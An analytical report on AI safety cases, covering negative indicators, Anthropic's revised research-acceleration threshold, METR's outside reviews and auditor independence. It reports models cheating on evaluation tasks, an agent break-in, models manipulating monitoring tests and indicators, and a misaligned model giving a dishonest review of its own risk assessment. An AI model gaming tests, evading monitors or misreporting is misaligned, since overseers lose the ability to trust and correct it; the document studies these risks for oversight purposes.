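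Padding the list with trivial doubts is easier to deal with. Adding 20 and refuting them all would change the keypad result from "four out of six" to "24 out of 26", but the same two doubts would remain. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a case or only restore it to its level before the doubt was raised. On a probabilistic view, refuting a doubt should raise confidence only as much as the doubt had lowered it, so refuting one with a 0.1% chance of being true should make almost no difference.

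Leaving out the hard defeaters is the bigger danger. In the earlier example, the developer ran five task suites, dropped the one its model failed, and reported the other four. A defeater search would expose this only if someone wrote down the doubt "unless the developer ran other relevant tests with worse results". The developer would then have to list every test, leave the doubt open, or lie. This would be a good standard defeater for every AI safety case, because nobody would have to rely on the author to think of it. For less predictable problems, the developer needs challengers who didn't write the case.

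### When should the search stop?

Someone can always raise another doubt. A review might have missed a problem, the people who checked the review might have been careless, and so on. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that this disturbs most people at first. They propose stopping when a claim is so obvious that no further doubt is credible, and marking that point in the diagram so that others can disagree.

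Stopping when further doubts no longer seem credible is reasonable for a keypad, but it depends on the author's judgement, and a biased author can follow every step of the method and still stop too soon. The team behind the Nimrod safety case, for example, assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", so its members would have stopped finding further doubts credible very early.

When to stop searching also depends on how much is at stake. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit for a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is a one-in-ten-million chance per year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a safety case contains a serious mistake, and that one in a thousand such mistakes leads to a disaster of this size within a year. The risk from mistakes in the case would then be one in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit. Leaving 1% doubt might be good enough for many ordinary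 products, but here the search would have to go much further, or the developer would need independent protection in case the argument is wrong.

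## Can a safety case say in advance what would overturn it?

A safety case can name in advance the observations that would overturn it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains a similar provision. The hard part is sticking to those criteria. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented attempt, and the company reworded it twice within five months of introducing it.

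A negative indicator is an observation, named in advance, that would show a safety claim is false or no longer supported. Defeater searches deal mostly with doubts someone has while writing the case, but a claim that was true at release can become false later, when a model gets better tools or a monitoring system breaks. Naming the observation early also limits motivated reasoning. An author who wrote in March that a score of 60% would overturn the case can't easily decide in June that 60% is acceptable.

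### Spies, cars and updated safety cases

Intelligence analysts have long kept lists of indicators, which are events that would signal a change in a situation. During the Cold War, American warning staff watched for agreed signs that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Today, an analyst breaks a question such as a country's stability into factors, imagines how each could improve or worsen, lists events that would signal the change, and regularly checks the list against the news. Randolph Pherson, who writes handbooks on these techniques, wants an indicator to be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is probably the hardest to achieve, because the event has to point to one scenario and not to its rivals. In the trial with 50 British analysts, many of the observations the trained analysts named failed this test.

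UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators tied directly to the safety case. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to check whether a particular claim still holds. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car keeps a safe distance from cyclists. The indicator could be the number of times per million miles that the car passes within three feet of one. If that rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false, even if the car has never hit anyone.

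Waiting for accidents would take far too long. If human drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is no worse. Close passes are much more common, so they reveal a problem sooner. Early warning matters even more for AI, where the aim is to avoid the first catastrophe.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI models. Developers would write a safety case that software can partly check and link indicators to it. If a measurement was bad, the software would flag the claims that depend on it, and people would then revise the case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on the cyber template. The demonstration suggests that tracking which claims depend on which measurements is feasible, but a template can't show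 whether developers would notice failures earlier.

A simpler option is an expiry date. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer needs a new case after a year's expected progress. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a limit is easy to check, but it doesn't help if a claim fails within the scope.

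### A worked example

To be usable, an indicator needs a link to one claim, a threshold, someone who measures it, and a consequence. Here is an invented example for a company whose AI agents work on its internal systems:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Monitoring catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts by the company's AI agents |
| Threshold | Testers plant ten mock attempts a week, and an alarm goes off if monitoring misses three or more |
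| Who measures it | A team that didn't build the monitoring and has no launch to protect |
| Consequence | After one alarm, staff investigate. After a second within four weeks, the agents lose access to sensitive systems |

If monitoring catches 95% of attempts, it will miss three or more out of ten in about 1% of weeks. If a software update has lowered that rate to 80% without anyone noticing, it will miss that many in roughly 30% of weeks.

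Suppose staff put the chance that the monitoring has failed at 5%. One alarm raises it to about 61%:

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.61

This justifies an investigation, but there is still a 39% chance that nothing is wrong. A second alarm in the next four weeks would raise the probability of failure to about 97%. Four weeks without another alarm would lower it to 28%, still far above the original 5%.

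Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. The chance of catching a real failure within eight weeks is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Most companies would accept those odds for one indicator. But a safety case with 20 such indicators would produce about ten false alarms a year, and after investigating ten of them, staff will be tempted to raise the thresholds or stop investigating.

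Even a poor indicator can be much better than none. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An indicator with a 5% chance of detecting the gap each week would have had about a 91% chance of detecting it within eleven months. Comparing the total number of conversations with the number the classifiers had screened would probably have revealed it almost immediately.

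### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. For the most capable models, signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, they must update the report.

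The code requires companies to write negative indicators, but they don't have to include a number, link each indicator to a particular claim, or name a person to check it. A company could write that its justification would fail "if the model's capabilities increased substantially", which is true of every model and would never force anyone to act. If an indicator is met, the company's immediate obligation is only to produce a new report, although other parts of the code require companies to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are no longer acceptable. Companies send the full reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell how specific the indicators are.

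### What the developers promise

Developers' frameworks are more specific about automated AI research. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

| Developer | What would cross the threshold | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review |
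| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI speeds up progress substantially beyond historical rates, or could automate any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

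Doubling the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's requires a fivefold speedup. However, the consequence of crossing OpenAI's threshold is much stronger. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so it has the most room to decide afterwards whether its threshold was crossed.

When a model reaches its threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Neither condition seems likely to be met soon. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

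### Tests that models outgrew

In 2023 Anthropic specified in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. In October 2024 it replaced those tests with a looser requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or be overly cautious, and that the best tests change too often for its board to approve each one.

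In the same update, Anthropic weakened an automatic trigger. Previously, a model whose ability to copy itself and adapt reached a certain level required stricter safeguards. After the update, reaching that level led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such a model would not yet need the safeguards. These reasons are plausible, but a team that chooses its tests late can choose tests that suit its conclusion.

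The tests for automated research then became saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal their limits. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating entry-level research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic responded sensibly to this uncertainty. Crossing the threshold would have required it to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it accepted much of this obligation before deciding whether the threshold had been crossed. It still needed evidence to make that decision, and used the survey of 16 employees.

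When METR (2026) reviewed that evidence in May, it asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change before the danger arrives. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that outside evaluators were also having more trouble measuring the abilities that matter for AI research.

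Test saturation could itself be a negative indicator. A developer that bases an inability argument on a test could state at the start that the claim loses its support once a model scores above, say, 80%. The developer would then have to find a harder test or give up the claim while the original test could still measure improvement.

### One threshold, three wordings

Anthropic introduced its current threshold for the pace of research in February 2026 and revised it in April and July:

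| Version | When AI has sped up progress enough to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects it to be, and continuing the trend "could" bring more acceleration |
| July | Progress is also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI helped significantly, and more acceleration "seems likely" |

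Readers noticed that the February wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* could refer to doubling the progress of AI or to doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the progress of AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must make research labour roughly four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need for experiments and which improves models directly when used for training. If the threshold referred to productivity rather than overall progress, Anthropic would have crossed it much earlier.

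Anthropic wanted the July wording to exclude cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 12, but would improve by only 6 without AI's help. Progress is then twice what it would be without AI, as the April wording requires, but only 1.2 times the old pace, which is too little to meet the July wording. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace is weaker evidence of that.

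This is a reasonable change, but the timing is awkward. It adds one condition and tightens another, so it can only make the threshold harder to reach. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date of the August risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Anthropic attributes the change to issues that came up in discussion. Outsiders can't tell whether the people who made the change had seen figures close to two, or whether the conclusion would have been different under the April wording.

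### Why METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it

In its November review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had estimated the speedup at just below two, which was too close to the threshold to show whether the models had crossed it.

METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The cause of the speedup was also uncertain. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

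METR also published a broader assessment in October. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated subjectively that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. AP (2026) summarised the assessment as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader and more certain claim than METR's.

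Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This may well be right, but the argument has a gap. The July wording compares today's pace with the *fastest* extended period before AI helped significantly, while METR's comparison period may have included a slower stretch. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a speedup of 1.9 falls to about 1.6 under the July wording.

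An outside evaluator needs access to internal models' results to check this indicator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling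 that it only expects.

Counting expected acceleration is useful because measurements of pace arrive late. Suppose progress suddenly doubles and a company tracks the average over the past year. After six months the average shows a speedup of 1.5, and it reaches 2 only after a full year, when the company has already made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier amendment to the filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

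The indicator fired, and Anthropic disclosed this at an inconvenient time, although the law penalises companies that hide important risks from investors. Little new action followed. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". It had already launched its ambitious security projects by April, and METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report. The main new obligation seems to be outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models.

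### Who is allowed to move the threshold?

A company that can rewrite its thresholds is only partly bound by them. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, that people could easily think the policy left the company no choice, when Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

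Never changing a threshold would be worse. The February wording was ambiguous, and a company that kept it would have spent the autumn arguing about what it meant. A threshold set too low can also make a company work on a danger that doesn't exist, which makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

A better rule would require Anthropic to report its verdict under both the old and the new wording for a year after any change. This would take little extra work, and readers could see whether the revision had changed the verdict. Anthropic already publishes a log of its changes and keeps old versions online, which makes part of this possible. It could also give the trust a veto over changes that make a threshold harder to reach. In April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

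### Gaming the indicator

People who know a threshold and dislike the consequence of crossing it can stay below it without lying. An engineer could tune a monitor to catch the kinds of attempt that testers usually plant, and it would pass every week while missing other kinds. Opinion polls are even easier to influence. Brinsa describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to rate how much AI sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and they would be even weaker evidence if a high answer could delay a launch.

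Models may game indicators too. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, and that at the research threshold AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Suppose that in the worked example a misaligned model helps run the monitoring tests and cuts the weekly chance of an alarm after a failure from 30% to 2%. The chance of catching the failure within eight weeks drops from 94% to 15%, and an alarm would raise a 5% suspicion to only 9.5%. The weekly reports would not reveal the change, because a gamed indicator and a healthy system both produce weeks without alarms.

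Keeping the planted cases secret helps with some of this. A developer can publish the claim, the threshold and the consequence, while an outside auditor chooses the cases and hides them from staff and models. The auditor would also have to vary the cases, because a monitor can learn a fixed set.

### Dangers that nobody listed

People can only write an indicator for a claim they have thought of. A company that tracks how much AI speeds up research will learn nothing from that figure about agents breaking into outside systems, as happened in the cyber exercises of 2026. Adding more indicators might not help, because teams tend to write them for the dangers they already worry about.

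A safety case can still include an indicator of whether its list of hazards is complete. The author claims that the list covers every serious way the system could cause harm, and states that a serious incident or near miss outside the list would refute this claim. After one such event, the team would review the whole list, not just the hazard that caused the event. For this to work, someone other than the author has to decide whether an incident was on the list, since a heading as broad as "misuse of tools" can be stretched afterwards to cover almost anything.

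## Does adversarial review find what authors miss?

Adversarial review does find problems that authors miss. In 2025, questions from METR led Anthropic to find evidence against a claim it had made to the reviewers about how it trained its models, and Anthropic then corrected its risk report. But nobody has measured what share of a safety case's flaws reviewers find, or which kind of reviewer finds the most. Experiments on group decisions suggest that people who really disagree make better critics than people assigned to disagree.

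### Assigned critics and sincere ones

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter. One person argued against the majority view. In some groups this person really disagreed, and in others everyone knew the person was playing a role. The other members came up with more and better ideas in response to real dissent than to any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. In one version, the others knew the advocate really held the opposing view, so the role itself seems to have weakened the effect.

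Another study by Nemeth and colleagues, *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, suggests a reason. After hearing a devil's advocate, people tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A safety team could easily do the same, improving the defence of its case without devising any new tests.

In a 2002 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and recorded what information each group asked for before making a decision. In some groups all three members preferred the same option at the start, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from asking mainly for information that supported their preference. The difference was partly due to confidence, since people who all agree feel surer and see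 less reason to check.

An assigned critic is still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. That is a real drawback for a company, and may be why managers tend to prefer mild criticism. Many of these experiments used students and invented business problems, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a critic would find a technical flaw.

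A developer that wants sincere disagreement can choose reviewers who already disagree, since it can't order its staff to do so sincerely. For example, Anthropic could have asked the five employees who initially gave the higher answer in its staff survey to review the argument that they were wrong.

### Considering the opposite

Authors can also try to criticise their own work. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one supporting each side. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, prompting participants to consider the opposite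 again worked better than telling them to be fair.

The instruction is easy to apply to AI evaluations. If a model fails a task suite and the team wants to drop the suite as badly designed, the team should ask whether it would have looked for design faults if the model had passed.

Asking for too many doubts can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than those asked for two did, apparently because they found ten hard to think of. A team that struggles through a long defeater checklist could similarly conclude that there is little to doubt. Lord and colleagues' question avoids this problem because people answer it about one piece of evidence at a time.

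### What METR's reviews changed

Anthropic's arrangements with METR are the best-documented outside reviews of AI safety cases. The terms have varied a lot:

| Work | Time | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
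| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto the whole review, and had one passage reworded |
| Pace of AI research | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | About 15 interviews, plus internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
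| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Ongoing | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto, but can require redactions in preset categories |

The 2025 pilot report had two reviewers, Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. Early on, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not directly trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, for example by penalising it for writing about deception. Such training would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

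Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The reviewers found this problem by asking what a reassuring statement was based on, and could not have found it by reading the draft, however carefully.

METR also wanted to check the answers against what employees knew. Anthropic put out a call for volunteers, and METR could talk to them privately, but it interviewed only one person before publishing. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. This is weak reassurance, because if one in ten suitable employees knew of a problem, a single interview would have had a 10% chance of reaching one.

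An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues no longer appear. According to Bowman and colleagues, working with the two review teams also led Anthropic to substantially revise its threat models and supported changes to training that should make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. The training changes are especially valuable because they could make future models safer, while most revisions only improve the argument. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

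Other advice was correct but didn't keep Anthropic from missing an incident. In October 2025, METR told Anthropic that claims of "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened three months later, and Anthropic overlooked it until August.

### Two reviews of one report

For the Opus 4.6 report, METR sent Anthropic a first review after two weeks. Anthropic revised the report within a week, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic's argument about dangerous goals relied too heavily on reinforcement learning as their source, when they might also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted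 these described, ideally, as claims that a test could refute.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still lists its agreement as "uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment.

METR published both versions of its review and recommends the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it. This is good practice, because someone who read only the second version would see eight fewer issues and underestimate how much the authors had missed.

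The correspondence also revealed errors that made the model look more dangerous. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. This was the right response, because an error in either direction is a reason to suspect others.

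In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not used identical methods to look for cheating in both models. This made METR less confident that the alignment assessment would have caught other misbehaviour.

Attacking a safeguard can reveal more flaws than reading about it. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A successful attack on the monitoring is also harder to dispute than a reviewer's doubts about it.

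METR has agreed with the overall risk rating in all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including the two on automated research and the one on misalignment in August. This agreement is weak evidence of whether METR is lenient, because a strict reviewer would also have agreed five times if the risk really was low. The February review of automated research is better evidence that METR was not just approving Anthropic's work, because METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

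### From questions to keys

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team much deeper access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

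The terms are better than those of the Opus 4.6 review. According to the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

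This kind of access could expose omissions that no reader of a finished document can see. If a developer leaves out a failed task suite, a visiting reviewer has to think to ask about it and then trust the answer. Someone with an employee's access to internal tools might come across the results or hear about them from the engineer who ran the tests. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

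But access doesn't guarantee that the reviewers will look in the right place. Anthropic's staff had full access to the transcripts of the hacking exercises and still overlooked the Opus 4.6 break-in. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Claude reviews its own risk assessment

Claude reviewed the August 2026 misalignment argument at Anthropic's request and raised the concern that training might have made the alignment assessment less informative. This is a serious criticism because the assessment was a large part of the evidence that Claude behaves well. METR had raised similar doubts about earlier models.

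An AI reviewer can read a long report and its supporting files quickly, and a developer can run it on every draft. It also has no shares in the company and no career to protect. But if the model under review has dangerous goals, the reviewer may share them, and then its review may not be honest.

Suppose a draft has a serious gap. An honest model would report it 60% of the time, while a misaligned model that benefits from the gap would report it only 10% of the time, so their reviews would come back clean 40% and 90% of the time. If the developer initially saw a 5% chance that the model was misaligned, a clean review should raise that to about 11%. METR's long lists of issues suggest that most drafts have gaps, so a clean review should not be very reassuring.

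With the same numbers, a critical review would lower the suspicion from 5% to about 1%. But a capable misaligned model would know that criticism looks honest. If it reported the gap 55% of the time, or offered a less important criticism instead, the review would be almost no evidence about its goals. Claude's concern about training is therefore poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy, but it is still useful because people can check whether it is correct.

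Developers could test for favouritism by giving the model two copies of the same risk report, one about itself and one that appears to be about another company's model. If it finds more flaws in the second copy, it is favouring itself. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might recognise the test. Reviews by other companies' models would also help. In its March review, METR recommended using several different language models for important checks, such as scans of training environments, to reduce the risk that the models collude or all miss the same problem. It also wanted people to verify the models' judgements.

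### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and is too close to Anthropic. Under accounting rules, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

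METR itself has disclosed much of the evidence for this criticism. Gyges quotes its statement that some METR staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. In its pilot assessment of several companies, METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. It let companies leave the pilot silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

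Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing. Letting companies withdraw silently is more worrying because it could hide bad results, just as dropping a task suite could. The assessments that appear will then tend to come from companies that expected to do well. METR defends the option by saying that companies took part voluntarily and some might have refused without it.

Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR runs on donations, although AI companies also give it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need any one company's fees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research. That work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which supports Gyges's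 point about staffing.

Gyges is clearly right about authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR can't make a company act on its findings. It can only publish them, and it needs access from Anthropic to do that well. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it could not veto publication, which answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. The claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all goes too far, because METR has shown that it can find flaws. Its questions led to a correction in the pilot report, and it publicly contradicted Anthropic on several points.

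### Publishing the evidence

If evaluators published their evidence, outsiders would not have to rely so much on the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Competing companies could learn from each other's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast progress, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

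Cotra also doubts that the field is ready for audits, because companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or refute. She would rather evaluators investigate the open questions and produce new evidence. This fits METR's reviews, where some of the most useful findings came from outside the documents. Cotra works at METR, but her proposal would make METR easier to criticise, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

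METR's next major report, its November assessment of the pace of research, fell well short of this standard. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described for the embedded team in October. METR could still say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

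This disclosure is useful because readers know that something important is missing, but they still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence well. One compromise would be to show the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator with no ties to METR or Anthropic, and publish whether the two evaluators agree. That would give readers a check on METR's judgement without giving competitors the data.

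### What the law requires

Most outside review of safety cases is still voluntary. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits, which large frontier developers will need every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

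An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its published framework could approve one that ran every promised test but drew the wrong conclusion from the results. To find the kind of flaws METR found, the auditor would also have to examine the developer's argument and the evidence behind it.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced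 their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model has hidden goals. But the experiment is better evidence on auditors' independence than anything from the AI industry. It suggests that a state requiring audits should also assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work.

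### Planting flaws in safety cases

To find out which reviewers work best, researchers would need to give them safety cases with known flaws and count how many they find. Researchers have planted flaws in AI models to test auditors, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants flaws in safety cases and compares different kinds of reviewer.

In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 peer reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted in each. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine, or 29%. Short training helped only slightly. If reviewers of safety cases did equally well and missed flaws independently, three of them together would find 64%. They would probably find fewer, because people tend to notice the same obvious errors.

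An experiment on safety cases should include flaws that take different kinds of access to find:

| Planted flaw | What a reviewer would need to find it |
|---|---|
| The summary is more reassuring than the section it summarises | The text |
| Two tests share a blind spot, but the case counts them as independent | The text and technical knowledge |
| The list of hazards leaves out a serious one | Imagination, or experience of real incidents |
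| The developer dropped a failed task suite | Test records, or staff who know about it |
| A statement about training is false | Training records |

The researchers would write several realistic safety cases with supporting files and plant eight flaws in each case. They would then randomly assign reviewers to conditions. Some reviewers would have helped write the case, some would be colleagues assigned as devil's advocates, and some would have said beforehand that they doubted the conclusion. One group of outside experts would get only the text, and another would get all the files. AI models would review the same cases. Some reviewers would get copies without planted flaws, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise score well.

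The experiment could be done in 300 working days of reviewer time, roughly twice the effort of METR's eleven-week assessment. Reliably distinguishing a group that finds 30% of the flaws from one that finds 50% would take about 93 chances to find a flaw per group, or 12 reviewers each looking for eight flaws. Reviewers differ in skill, so 20 per group would be safer. The total assumes five groups of that size and three days per reviewer.

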